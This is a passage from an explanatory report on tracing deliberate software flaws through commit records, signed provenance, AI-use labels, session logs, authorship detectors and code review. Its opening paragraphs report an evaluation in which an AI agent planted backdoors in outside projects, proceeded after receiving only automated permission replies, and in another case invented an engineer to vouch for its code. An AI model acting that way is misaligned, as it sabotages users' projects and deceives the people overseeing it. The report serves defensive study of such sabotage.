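An explicit prohibition made the attacks about 30 times rarer, so an operator's instructions are useful evidence of intent. An operator who forbade an agent to touch outside projects probably didn't want it to plant a backdoor in one. A missing prohibition is weak evidence of intent, because honest operators forget to write one, as AISI did.

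In a subset of runs that AISI chose because they seemed more likely to go wrong, Astra tried to ask for permission 81% of the time. In 27% of them, it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. A logged request for permission is therefore not proof that a person approved the action.

Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, so it might behave better in a real project. OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. But AISI cautions that other models have mistaken a real environment for a simulated one and then taken unauthorized actions in it.

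### When the flaw is only a bug

PromptMink and the myNetwork pull request both contained programs whose only purpose was to attack someone. Once people had examined the code, they could dispute who was responsible but not whether it was a mistake. DeepSeek-R1's flaws were ordinary bugs, and there is no good evidence that anyone intended them. None of these cases involved a bug that someone was known to have planted and then blamed on AI.

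The myNetwork case would have gone differently if the agent had submitted the same working fix with an ordinary programming error in it. Demir might not have noticed anything. If he had, running the code would probably have shown only that the fix worked, and the claim that the error was an accident would have been reasonable. The invented engineer would still have been strong evidence against the agent, but nobody would have had much reason to investigate her.

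AISI could have discovered the intent anyway, because its monitoring had flagged unusual traffic and it had the agent's complete logs, but a maintainer who receives a pull request from a stranger has no such alerts or logs.

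## What signed records of source and builds can prove

Maintainers who lack AISI's logs still have some records to work with. Software can record each step as code travels from a programmer to a user, and someone can sign the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the record was signed with that private key and has not changed since. A valid signature does not show that the record is true or that the code is safe.

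Suppose a developer called Ana fixes a bug in a small library, and the fix ends up in an npm package. These are the records that could exist:

| Step | Record | Who vouches for it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana commits the change | Names, email addresses and dates | Nobody, unless Ana signs | With a signature, that someone used Ana's key |
| Ana uploads ("pushes") the commit | Account and time | The hosting site | Which account uploaded it, and when |
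| A maintainer accepts it | Source provenance | The hosting site, or a tool that watches it | Whether the change followed the project's rules |
| A build system makes the package | Build provenance | The build system | Which project and process produced the package |
| npm publishes the package | The package's fingerprint | npm | That users download the file npm accepted |
| A stranger rebuilds it | A second copy | The stranger | That this source really produces this package |

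### Names and dates on a commit

Git, the version control system that most projects use, records an author and a committer for each commit, with a date for each. The author and committer can differ, for example when a maintainer applies someone else's patch. The names and dates come from the computer that makes the commit, and its user can set them to anything.

GitHub's display can make a false name look more convincing. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* explains that GitHub looks up the commit's email address and shows the account registered to it, whoever made the commit. The person whose name appears isn't notified, according to Checkmarx, a security company. In June 2026 GitHub was declining to fix a weakness of this kind, according to Antipov (2026), *Фото ваше, код чужой* ("Your photo, someone else's code").

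This matters even in a case as thoroughly studied as xz. Lasse Collin is the recorded committer of the Landlock typo. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* concludes that this record probably wasn't forged, since Jia Tan hadn't forged the committer on many other changes. That inference is reasonable, but a signature would have been better evidence.

If Ana signs her commit, the signature covers the names and dates as well as the code. It doesn't prove that the date is right, because her computer supplied it. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* (2024) describes a partial remedy. GitHub checks the signature when the commit first arrives and records the time of the check, so the commit must have existed by then, whatever date it carries.

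*Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, 2025) found that signed commits were rare and that about 10% of commits could not be verified because the signing key was unknown. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) suggests that developers may not know about signing, find it hard to set up, or struggle to manage keys on several computers. A missing signature is therefore very weak evidence of anything, unless the supposed author normally signs everything.

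GitHub also signs commits that people make through its website, using its own key. Such a signature shows only that someone was logged in to Ana's account, not that they had her personal key. Holtgrave wants the site to distinguish the two kinds of signature. The Hacker News (2026) describes research showing that outsiders can re-encode some signatures without the key, which gives the same signed content a second identifier. Users who accept only one exact identifier are still protected.

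The account that pushed a commit is harder to fake than the name on it, because GitHub requires a login to push. GitHub's Activity view already lists pushes and the users who made them. According to *GitHub Ties Every Commit to the Account That Pushed It* (Smith, 2026), GitHub began attaching the pusher's identity to the commit itself in October 2026. Projects can also block a push if the committer's details don't match the account. So far this is a limited preview for Enterprise customers, so many volunteer projects can't use it yet.

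Checks like these need to be automatic because of the volume of commits. GitHub recorded 7.38 billion in September 2026, a surge that Smith (2026), in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*, attributes to AI agents. An agent that works on Ana's computer with her credentials can also sign and push as Ana, so these records identify her account but don't show whether she wrote the code or even saw it.

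### in-toto, Sigstore and SLSA

Once the maintainer has accepted Ana's fix, users need some way to connect the finished package with its source. An attestation can do this. The usual format comes from in-toto, an open-source project for recording the steps of a supply chain. An in-toto attestation has a statement with three main parts:

- The *subject* identifies a file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash.
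- The *predicate type* says what kind of claim follows, such as build provenance or a test result.
- The *predicate* contains the claim, such as "this build system made the file from this commit, using these instructions".

A signed envelope contains the statement. Anyone who trusts the signer can recalculate their file's hash to check that the statement is about that file.

Many projects use Sigstore, a free signing service, to avoid looking after signing keys for years. A developer or an automated build proves its identity through a provider that Sigstore recognizes, such as GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and expires within minutes. The user can discard the key after signing. A public log called Rekor keeps a record of the signing that its operators cannot delete without being detected. For an automated build,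 the certificate identifies a particular set of build instructions in a particular repository rather than a person.

A provenance attestation is worth more the harder it is to forge. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework, grades this difficulty. The current version, 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), added a track for source code to the existing one for builds. Tracks for build environments and dependencies are still in development.

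| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, but may be unsigned | The source is under version control |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the provenance | The project keeps its full history and a record of how each revision came about |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps signing secrets away from the build's own steps | The project's technical rules for changes apply continuously |
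| 4 | No such level | Two trusted people agree to each change |

SLSA's *Build* calls level 1 provenance "trivial to bypass or forge". At level 2, forging it takes an explicit attack, though possibly an easy one. According to SLSA, this should deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could get fired. At level 3, an attacker would need to exploit a vulnerability that is beyond the abilities of most adversaries.

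Sabotage is harder to deny at level 2 than at level 1. At level 1, a developer who ships a package that doesn't match its source can blame a messy computer, but that excuse doesn't work at level 2 for someone who broke into the hosted build platform to make the records match.

### Registries and rebuilding

npm has displayed signed provenance since 2023, and PyPI has accepted attestations since November 2024. Both use in-toto statements and Sigstore, and both leave provenance optional. They also offer trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts releases from a project's named build instructions instead of relying on a long-lived password or token that a thief could reuse.

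Someone has to check the provenance record. Under SLSA, users should know what provenance to expect for a package and compare it with what they received. A package from an unfamiliar repository should fail that comparison even if its signature is valid, but it would pass if the user checked only that a signature exists.

Reproducible builds let people check a package without trusting the platform that built it. The project removes accidental differences, such as timestamps, until anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. If Ana's package and a copy built by a stranger have the same hash, neither build system added anything, unless both added the same thing. Debian can now reproduce the large majority of its packages. Huawei's examiners in Britain tried to do something similar by matching running programs with inspected source.

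A reproducible build faithfully reproduces any flaw in the source. If Ana's fix contains a missing check, both copies will have it.

### What would have exposed the xz archive

The script that activated the xz backdoor was only in the release archives. Jia Tan's signatures on those archives were valid but did not help users detect the backdoor.

Build provenance at level 2 would have made this trick much harder. A hosted platform would have built the archive from the tagged commit, which did not contain the altered script. Jia Tan could still have uploaded a manually built archive, but it would have had no provenance, or provenance for a different file. Anyone who required matching provenance would have rejected it.

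Rebuilding the archive independently would also have revealed the script. Listing the differences between the archive and the repository would have been less effective, because legitimate archives also contain generated files that the repository lacks. An investigator would have had to regenerate those files with the same versions of the tools and see which one still differed. Some distributions avoided the problem by building from the repository instead. Cox's timeline records that Arch Linux switched to the Git repository for xz on March 28, 2024, and that the operating system Haiku moved to repository snapshots two days later.

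None of this would have stopped a trusted maintainer from attacking through the repository itself. The hidden program code was already there, inside the test files. Jia Tan could have committed the script too, at the risk of another developer noticing it. The highest source level would have required a second person to approve the change, which would have helped only if that person recognized the danger.

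The Landlock typo would have passed every provenance check. It was in the repository, under plausible names, and an uncompromised build platform would have correctly attested that the release came from that source.

### A malicious package with valid provenance

On August 28, 2026, an attacker published ten malicious versions of @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen, an npm package that generates code for web applications. The package had about 671,000 downloads a month, according to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026). Eight versions contained a heavily disguised program that ran during installation, and the other two were test runs. Wiz's *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen compromised in supply chain attack* (2026) says the program collected passwords and keys, sent them out through GitHub and tried to spread. The eight versions stayed available for about three hours.

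An outsider opened two pull requests, commented, and got the project's own release system to publish the malware, without stealing a password. The release instructions ran whenever anyone left a certain comment on a pull request, without checking who had left it. They then fetched the code from that pull request and ran it in a process with permission to publish to npm.

Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* reports that the malicious release "shipped with valid npm provenance". Sharma (2026), in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow*, explains that the provenance correctly tied the package to GitHub's build service and to the repository's release instructions. The provenance did not show that a maintainer had approved the release or that anyone had reviewed the code, and the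 release matched no reviewed source.

A stricter comparison could have caught the attack. The project used comments only to publish trial versions, whose numbers all began with 0.0.0, and stable releases were supposed to start from a version tag. A stable version from a run started by a comment should therefore have looked wrong. To catch it, someone would have had to write these rules down and have a tool enforce them before installation. The release process also fell short of SLSA's third build level because it ran a stranger's code where that code could obtain publishing credentials.

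An earlier case came in May, when attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular family of web development tools. Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026) describes the attack as the first documented supply chain worm to carry valid signed provenance. The provenance recorded that the build had run on the main branch of TanStack's repository. Patch Day Alert's *The malware was signed. The signature was real. The package was poison* (2026) points out that this record was accurate, but the attacker was active inside the build.

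In August, the records did narrow down the cause, pointing to the release process rather than a maintainer's laptop or a stolen npm password. The pull requests showed which GitHub account had started the attack. The maintainer removed the faulty trigger less than three hours after the first malicious version appeared.

The signed records did not identify the person behind the account. Benamou (2026) notes in *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen* that police in Australia had arrested the people behind TeamPCP, a group linked to the same family of malware, about a day earlier. The attack could have used access the group had left behind, or someone else could have picked up its tools.

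The malware was obviously deliberate. The missing check in the release instructions is more relevant to deniability, because a saboteur on the project could have left it out on purpose for an outsider to exploit. Nothing suggests that this happened, and it is a common kind of mistake, but the provenance would have been the same whether the omission was deliberate or accidental.

### PolinRider and commits under an innocent name

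In the PolinRider campaign, which researchers link to North Korea, the records attributed the attackers' changes to the developers they had hacked. The attackers infect developers' computers, often through fake job interviews, and use the developers' own GitHub access to add malware to their projects. By late November 2026, the security company Apiiro had counted at least 7,609 affected repositories belonging to 2,330 accounts, according to ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026). The attackers hit 2,040 of them between October 27 and November 6.

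The malware rewrites a commit that the developer has already made instead of adding a new one. It keeps the original author, message and date, then replaces the old history on GitHub with a "force push". In the project's history, the developer then appears to have added the malicious code weeks or months ago, in a change with an ordinary description.

OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Jumps the Fence to Go, Packagist, npm, PyPI* describes a June 23 attack in which the attackers took over one developer's account and rewrote several repositories almost simultaneously. The commit history showed nothing for that day because the attackers had reused a commit from May 3. An investigator who trusted that date might have asked the developer to explain what they were doing in May, and any answer would have sounded evasive.

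GitHub's activity log is more reliable, since it shows the force push and its actual time. However, it lists the developer's account as the pusher, because the attackers used the developer's access. The entry is accurate but misleading about who made the push. GitHub's new pusher identity would presumably also show the developer's account.

Several other kinds of evidence can clear the developer:

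- A rewritten commit has a different hash from the original, so anyone with an older copy can show what changed. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* studied rewriting across 111 million repositories preserved by Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. It found that rewriting also has legitimate uses, so a force push alone is not proof of tampering.
- Rewriting breaks the original signature. If the developer always signed, the attackers would need the signing key as well, and GitHub's first check of the new commit would date from the attack. This is less helpful if the key was on the infected computer.
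- Many repositories changing within minutes looks like an automated attack, especially if the same malware turns up in thousands of other people's projects.

The last of these is probably the most persuasive. A developer whose project contains PolinRider's known malware can very plausibly blame the campaign. That explanation would be much weaker for a subtle flaw in one project's login code, because it would not resemble anything else in the campaign. A saboteur could still blame a stolen account, but an investigator could test that story against the activity log and the developer's computer.

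Maintainers may also give a colleague the benefit of the doubt. In January 2026, developers of Plone, a system for managing websites, found that someone had used a past contributor's account to force-push disguised code. They wrote to the Openwall security mailing list that they had "no reason to distrust the user", so they assumed someone had broken into his account (Openwall, 2026). That was a sensible first assumption, but Jia Tan's colleagues also had no reason for distrust until March 2024.

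Sometimes a developer commits malicious code without knowing it. Trend Micro describes a related attack in which victims open an infected project and later push the code to GitHub themselves. The code comes from the right person, account and computer, and a signature on it would be genuine.

Separate publishing credentials limited the damage. OpenSourceMalware found that the rewritten GitHub projects did not lead directly to malicious releases on npm or PyPI, where publishing requires its own credential. The registries for Go and PHP take code straight from the repository, so a stolen GitHub account was enough to release malicious code there. In November 2026, The Hacker News reported no sign that the campaign's newest malware, found in 375 repositories, had spread through npm or PyPI.

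### From an account to a reason

Signed records can show which account, source and build system produced a package, so they can rule out some excuses. Ana cannot blame the build server for a flaw if a rebuild shows it was already in her commit, and she cannot claim that someone else merely put her name on the commit if GitHub recorded her account pushing it. The records do not show whether she wrote the flawed code or, if she did, why.

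Defenders of these records can reply that nobody can investigate intent without first knowing whom to investigate. Suppose someone deliberately altered a package, and 20 people at the project, the build service or the registry had the opportunity. If the records show that the alteration was already in the accepted commit, perhaps only the author and the reviewer remain. An investigator can examine two people's emails, searches and AI conversations far more closely than 20 people's. Knowing when the alteration was made also helps the investigator choose which messages to read.

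Knowing who made a change helps investigators establish responsibility and intent. Davis Lu's searches counted against him only because investigators knew to look at his account, and Kurt Roeckx's emails cleared him because the change to Debian's OpenSSL carried a reliable name and date. In the unsolved 2003 attempt to sabotage Linux, everyone could see that the change was malicious, but the name on it was false and the inquiry went no further.

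Occasionally the history reveals a purpose. In December 2026 Apiiro recovered 80,409 deleted commands from 104 public GitHub repositories that spies had used to control infected computers. ThreatRoundup's *GitHub Kept Every Order* (2026) reports that the commands covered two years and requested 2,902 distinct files, including some from Taiwan's opposition party and the Philippine Coast Guard. *GitHub History Exposes Two Years of Chinese Espionage Orders* (Arghire, 2026) describes the operators as Chinese-speaking. These commands showed what the operators wanted, but a flawed line of code rarely shows what its author intended, and the commit message gives only the reason the author chose to write down.

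Signed records are least useful against a programmer who blames an AI tool. Such a programmer usually admits submitting the code from their own account, so proving who submitted it and when does not settle the dispute. An investigator would need to know whether the programmer asked the tool for the flaw or noticed it before submitting the code, and signed commits and build provenance do not record that.

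## Recording and checking whether AI wrote the code

Suppose Ana's bug fix turns out to let strangers log in without a password, and she says an AI tool wrote it. She may be telling the truth, or she may have written the flaw herself and blamed the tool. The first thing to check is the commit, which may have a label naming the tool.

### Co-author lines and bot accounts

Many coding tools add a line to the commit message that names the tool as a co-author. The line is ordinary text that Git doesn't check, so whoever makes the commit can add or delete it. A signature on the commit doesn't show that the line is true.

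Labels identifying AI-written code are often missing. OpenClaw's developers removed most of theirs, and some tools never add any. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Vibe Security Radar looks for traces of about 50 tools, but by March 24, 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab had linked only eight of them to the 78 vulnerabilities it had counted. Some of the others may have few users, but several probably leave no traces for the radar to find.

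A label can also be false without anyone having lied. In March 2026, Microsoft added a setting to its code editor, VS Code, that credits Copilot as co-author of AI-generated code. The setting was off by default until April 16, when Microsoft merged a change that turned it on without a release note or any notice to users, according to It's FOSS. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that for a while the editor credited Copilot even on commits Copilot had not helped with, and even when the user had disabled AI features. A Copilot label from a VS Code user in that period is therefore almost no evidence that AI helped write the code. The label could help a saboteur who wrote every line by hand, or get an honest programmer into trouble with an employer who forbids AI tools.

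Some AI agents have their own accounts on the hosting site. A push from a bot account is better evidence that AI wrote the code than a line of text, but it doesn't show who gave the agent its task or what they asked for. An agent can also work through a person's account, as one apparently did at Fedora, so a human name on a pull request doesn't show that a human wrote the code.

### The Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag

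The Linux kernel's developers asked people to label AI-assisted patches themselves. LWN reported that the developer Sasha Levin disclosed his use of AI in 2025 with a tag meant for human co-developers, and that a colleague suggested "Assisted-by" instead. By early 2026 the kernel's documentation required the new tag, which named the tool and the exact model version.

Jonathan Corbet, who maintains that documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. Developers could find the affected code if a court ruled against the model's maker over copyright, and they could check the model's code if it turned out to be prone to a particular kind of security flaw. Corbet said he couldn't guess whether either use would ever matter. The tag would also have helped an investigator who wanted to give the same model the same task to see whether it repeated the mistake.

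Too few Linux contributors tagged their AI-assisted code for the tags to show how much of it there was. In July 2026, Corbet found the disclosure tag on about 5% of the commits in a test release of Linux 7.2. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3, or about 10%, had the tag. One maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors were using AI.

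A missing tag was therefore very weak evidence that a patch had been written without AI help. If AI helped with half of all patches, and nobody added the tag falsely, 40 of every 90 untagged patches were AI-assisted. If it helped with 90% of all patches, 80 of every 90 untagged patches were.

Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash against people who use AI. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, observed that few people outside the core contributors bothered to disclose anything. He also objected to giving AI companies free advertising and proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, mentioned at least one maintainer who removed the tags before applying patches. Vlastimil Babka, another kernel developer, pointed out that people could deny using AI when challenged, because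 there was "no definite proof", and that the rule therefore penalized honest people.

Developers also had trouble deciding what to disclose. Levin asked in 2025 whether code completion counted. Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* gives a file that an assistant generated and a person cleaned up as an example of what to disclose. But in September 2026, The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* said that a maintainer who cleans up a generated patch by hand need not mention that it was generated. "The AI wrote it" is similarly vague, because a developer might mean that the tool wrote the whole function or only that it suggested the approach.

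On October 8, 2026, the maintainers agreed at their annual summit to drop the tag. In July, Greg Kroah-Hartman had wanted to get people to follow the rule, but by October he supported removing the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). The tag no longer appears in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*.

LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) complains that when terrible defects turn up, nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI introduced them. That was already true when 90% of changes were untagged. The maintainers still want to know how people made their patches, and the kernel's guidelines still ask contributors to name their tools, include short prompts or summarize long sessions, and identify the affected code. Following all of these guidelines leaves a much better record than the tag did.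 The summit suggested putting the information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. An investigator would then have to search the mailing list's archive, because the commit would no longer contain the information.

A rule requiring contributors to disclose AI use can be useful even when people ignore it. If a contributor doesn't declare any AI use and later blames AI for suspicious code, they either broke the rule or are lying now. But if most honest contributors also seem to ignore the rule, the earlier silence is only weak evidence of a lie.

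### What a session log could show

The log of a coding session is much more informative than a label. It can contain the programmer's requests, the tool's replies, the files the tool changed and any test results. Depending on the tool, copies may be on the programmer's computer, with the vendor or with an employer.

*Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) proposed a common format for such logs to the IETF, which develops internet standards. The format is based on 1,452 sessions with five coding tools. All five recorded what the user and the AI wrote and which commands the AI ran, including its edits to files. An investigator could therefore often reconstruct the code the tool produced and compare it with what Ana committed.

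| What the log contains | What it suggests | What else is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asked the tool to remove a login check | She wanted the weakness | The check was blocking a test, and she forgot to restore it |
| The tool warned her about the flaw, and she told it to carry on | She knew about the risk | She thought another part of the program dealt with it |
| The tool wrote a safe version, but the commit contains an unsafe one | The tool did not write the flaw | She broke the code while tidying it |
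| She made an ordinary request and committed the flawed answer unchanged | The tool wrote the flaw | She noticed the flaw and kept it |

The comparison in the third row is probably the most useful, because it tests her excuse directly. If the tool's last version contained the login check and the committed version does not, the tool didn't leave it out. She may still have removed it by mistake, as Kurt Roeckx did with a vital line in Debian's OpenSSL. A dismissed warning is more ambiguous, because it could show that she was reckless but not that she intended damage.

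Cursor's logs had no times, session identifiers or model names, so an investigator could not tell from them alone whether Ana had the conversation before she submitted the code or after someone accused her. OpenAI's Codex encrypts some of the model's reasoning, so an investigator would presumably need the company's help to read it.

Even a complete log covers only one session with one tool. It leaves out anything Ana asked another tool or discussed with another person, and it doesn't show which parts of the answer she read.

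### Attaching the record to the code

Since 2025, developers have proposed several ways to connect these records to the code. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from January, attributes each range of lines in a file to a human, an AI, both or an unknown source. It can also name the model and link to the conversation with it. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's coding agent Jules among the specification's supporters.

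To check Ana's login code, an investigator would find the last commit that changed the faulty line, open the trace for that commit, and look up the range that contains the line. If the trace links to a conversation, the investigator can then read what she asked for.

The link is optional, however, so a valid trace can consist of little more than a date, a file name and the claim that AI wrote lines 1 to 50. The specification also does not define where to store traces or what to do when a project merges or rewrites commits. The dispute over Snowflake's code began with changes that had been combined into one record, a problem Agent Trace does not yet solve.

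The format also doesn't include a signature. The open-source tool agentdiff signs its records, which list the agent, the model, an excerpt from the prompt and the exact lines of code. But if Ana controls the signing key and the computer that creates the record, she could sign a false record. Build provenance has the same weakness when developers produce it on their own machines.

A record signed by the tool's vendor during the session would be harder to fake. Birkholz and Heldt want both a signature and evidence of how the recording was made, so that others can trust that the conversation happened. But the signature is optional in their draft, and they had not yet tested the part that connects conversations to lines of code. A vendor also can't vouch for changes Ana made by hand outside the tool, or for a model she ran on her own computer. And the vendor may not be neutral, since it would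 probably prefer the flaw to be her fault.

### Privacy, cost and missing logs

Programmers have good reasons not to publish logs of their AI sessions, which may contain passwords, customers' data, an employer's secrets or embarrassing questions. Publishing only an excerpt reveals less, but the excerpt may omit text that would incriminate or clear the programmer.

Keeping logs on the programmer's computer protects privacy, but a programmer suspected of sabotage could delete or edit them, or lose them when replacing the computer. The agent-trace CLI, a tool based on Cursor's specification, stores its records there by default. Git AI, which also tracks the lines that agents write, works offline without a login.

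The logs would also have to be kept for years. Debian's flaw and Heartbleed both went unnoticed for well over a year, so a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had none left to check when either was found. Keeping every session for several years creates a large store of secrets that someone could steal. It also costs money, and even a modest cost may be too much for an unpaid maintainer.

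One compromise is to publish only a signed hash of the log and keep the log private. Birkholz and Heldt's format allows this, because the signature can cover a file stored elsewhere. If a dispute arose, Ana could show the log to an investigator, who could check that it matched the hash. She could still claim to have lost the log, but that would look worse after publishing its hash than never having kept logs.

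### Recognizing AI-written code from its text

Without a label or log, an investigator might try to recognize AI authorship from the code itself. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the Vibe Security Radar, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI-written code has "a recognizable feel to it". His team is working on models that would look at coding style and patterns across a whole project. Git AI's developers call such detection an "anti-pattern", a programmers' term for a bad practice, and instead have coding agents report which lines they wrote. The developers are promoting their own tool, but recent research gives their view some support.

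A detector is usually a program trained on examples of human and AI writing. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tried seven detectors designed for prose on code and found serious problems, because code is structured differently. The researchers then combined several detectors to compensate for each one's biases.

Training a detector on code is not enough if the training data is narrow. In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million samples in seven programming languages, including output from 43 models and some code written jointly by people and AI. They found that existing detectors worked poorly on languages and kinds of program outside their training data. They trained new detectors on the collection, but it dates from July 2025 and contains nothing from the models that programmers use now.

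*AICD Bench* (2026) is a larger test, with two million samples from 77 models in nine languages. In one task, detectors had to tell human code from AI code when the test material differed from the training material. The best detector was a fairly simple statistical method, and even it did worse than random guessing. This can happen when a detector learns a pattern that is reversed in new material. For example, if the AI code in its training data had more comments than the human code, it may mistake code from a new model that writes few comments for human code.

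Detectors did particularly badly on hybrid code, which combines human and AI work. This is a serious limitation because many programmers edit the code an AI tool gives them, and in a shared project several people may have changed the same function. Investigators usually need to know who wrote a particular line, which they can't learn from a verdict on the whole file.

Many dangerous flaws are omissions, such as a missing length or login check. A detector of AI-written code can't analyze missing code. It could suggest that AI wrote the surrounding function, but it can't show whether the AI left out the check or someone deleted it.

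### What an error rate means for an accused programmer

It would hurt Ana's case if the detector found that a human wrote the code, because that would suggest her excuse was false. The relevant error rate for her is therefore how often the detector mistakes AI-written code for human-written code.

Suppose 1,000 programmers blame AI for a flaw, and 900 of them are telling the truth. A detector wrongly labels 10% of AI-written code as human-written and correctly labels 80% of human-written code. These numbers are invented, and they assume a detector more accurate than real ones have been on unfamiliar code.

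| | Programmers | Detector's result is "human" |
|---|---|---|
| AI did write the code | 900 | 90 |
| The programmer wrote it | 100 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 170 |

Of the 170 programmers whose excuse the detector contradicts, 90 were telling the truth. That is more than half, so an error rate of 10% does not make the accusation 90% certain. The result is still evidence of a lie, with a likelihood ratio of eight, which raises the probability of a lie from 10% to 47%.

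If the honest programmers had edited the AI's code, the error rate might rise to 30%. The detector's results would then contradict 270 truthful programmers and the same 80 liars, so 77% of the people they contradicted would be telling the truth.

Even proof that a programmer falsely blamed AI for the code would not prove sabotage. The programmer might have been embarrassed by a mistake, or might have misremembered who wrote a line several months earlier. An investigator would need a separate estimate of how often saboteurs and other programmers make this false claim.

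The opposite result would help Ana only a little. If most programmers use AI, a saboteur's code may well be AI-written too.

### Whether the user noticed the flaw

The best record Ana could hope for is a log, signed by the vendor, showing that she asked for an ordinary login page, the tool left out the check, and she committed its answer unchanged. Such a log would confirm that the tool wrote the flaw and would contain no evidence that she asked for it. It should count in her favor, because a saboteur would not usually wait for a tool to make a useful mistake.

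But she may have read the answer, seen that the check was missing, and submitted the code because she wanted a way in. Unless she mentioned the flaw to the tool, the log would contain the same request and answer as if she had never noticed it.

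## Code review and rules that hold contributors responsible

Perhaps nobody will ever find out whether Ana noticed the missing login check. But her project can still try to catch such flaws before release, whatever their cause, and hold her responsible for all the code she submits, whether or not she wrote it.

### Approval by a second person

Two-person approval requires a trusted person other than the author to approve a change before it enters a project. Hosting sites can enforce this automatically. The rule is easy to get around unless it also applies to the project's administrators and an approval lapses when the author later edits the code. Under SLSA's strictest source level, an outside contributor's own agreement doesn't count, so two trusted people must approve the change.

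Two reviewers who each catch 40% of flaws would together catch 64% if their misses were unrelated. The actual share is probably lower, because reviewers are likely to overlook many of the same subtle mistakes, and each may read less carefully when the other is reading too.

Small projects may not have a second trusted person. By 2023, xz had two maintainers, Lasse Collin and Jia Tan. A two-person rule would have required Collin, who was already short of time, to approve every change by a colleague he trusted. Projects also have to be careful about whose approval they count, since the agent in the myNetwork case invented an engineer to vouch for its code.

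### How closely people review AI-written changes

Much of the research on reviewing AI-written code uses AIDev, a large collection of pull requests that AI agents submitted on GitHub in 2025. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review.

Agent pull requests get more human attention in well-known projects. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looked only at repositories with at least 500 GitHub stars and found that 1,249 of 11,048 agent pull requests (11%) had no human comment. The 11% also measures something different from the earlier figure, because a comment is not necessarily a review.

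Even when an agent's work is reviewed, the reviewer is often another agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined agent pull requests in popular repositories. Of those that received any review, agents alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and people and agents together reviewed 31%. (The paper gives the last figure as 40.34%, but its own count, 4,034 of 12,975, comes to 31%.) More than a quarter of the human comments gave an agent instructions instead of assessing the code.

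These records somewhat understate human oversight, because a maintainer can read a change and accept it without writing anything. But a project that relies on agents to check other agents takes a risk. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, warns against treating an AI tool's approval as a substitute for human review.

Some AI-written changes get more attention than human ones. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. Reviewers may have been more careful, or the code may have needed more correction. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agents' security-related pull requests received more than twice as many review comments as their other ones, and that maintainers merged them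 less often. This finding provides little evidence about flaws in changes that nobody thinks of as security-related.

Scrutiny also varies by coding agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports review records for 51.2% of pull requests by Copilot but only 5.4% of those by OpenAI's Codex. Copilot's pull requests averaged 3.6 human reviews each, the most of any agent in the study.

None of these studies measured how many flaws the reviewers caught. Rejection counts are a poor substitute, because maintainers reject changes for many other reasons. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which most of the agents' rejected pull requests were abandoned by reviewers, were duplicates, or failed builds or tests. It also cites a study in which most rejected pull requests had no comments on specific lines of code.

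### More code than maintainers can read

*AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarizes a paper by six authors for the Association for Computing Machinery's Technology Policy Council. They argue that AI has made code easy to write and submit, but a small group of trusted people must still judge all of it. Good contributions also add to the review load. Google says its CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, some to projects with millions of lines of code.

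Many reviewers are volunteers. The Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, took in about $2.4 million in 2024, less than 1% of the Linux Foundation's income. More paid reviewers would help against both accidental and planted flaws. Techdirt goes further and argues that paying maintainers properly is the only defense with a chance of working, but there are probably others.

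*575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) describes how a maintainer of Perl modules used AI to produce that many changes and 58 releases. The maintainer says they reviewed every pull request and are "accountable for every line that shipped". The pace was about 27 pull requests a day, which leaves less than 18 minutes for each in an eight-hour day with no days off. Many of the changes may have been tiny, but some introduced new bugs, which the maintainer says they dealt with within days.

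### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

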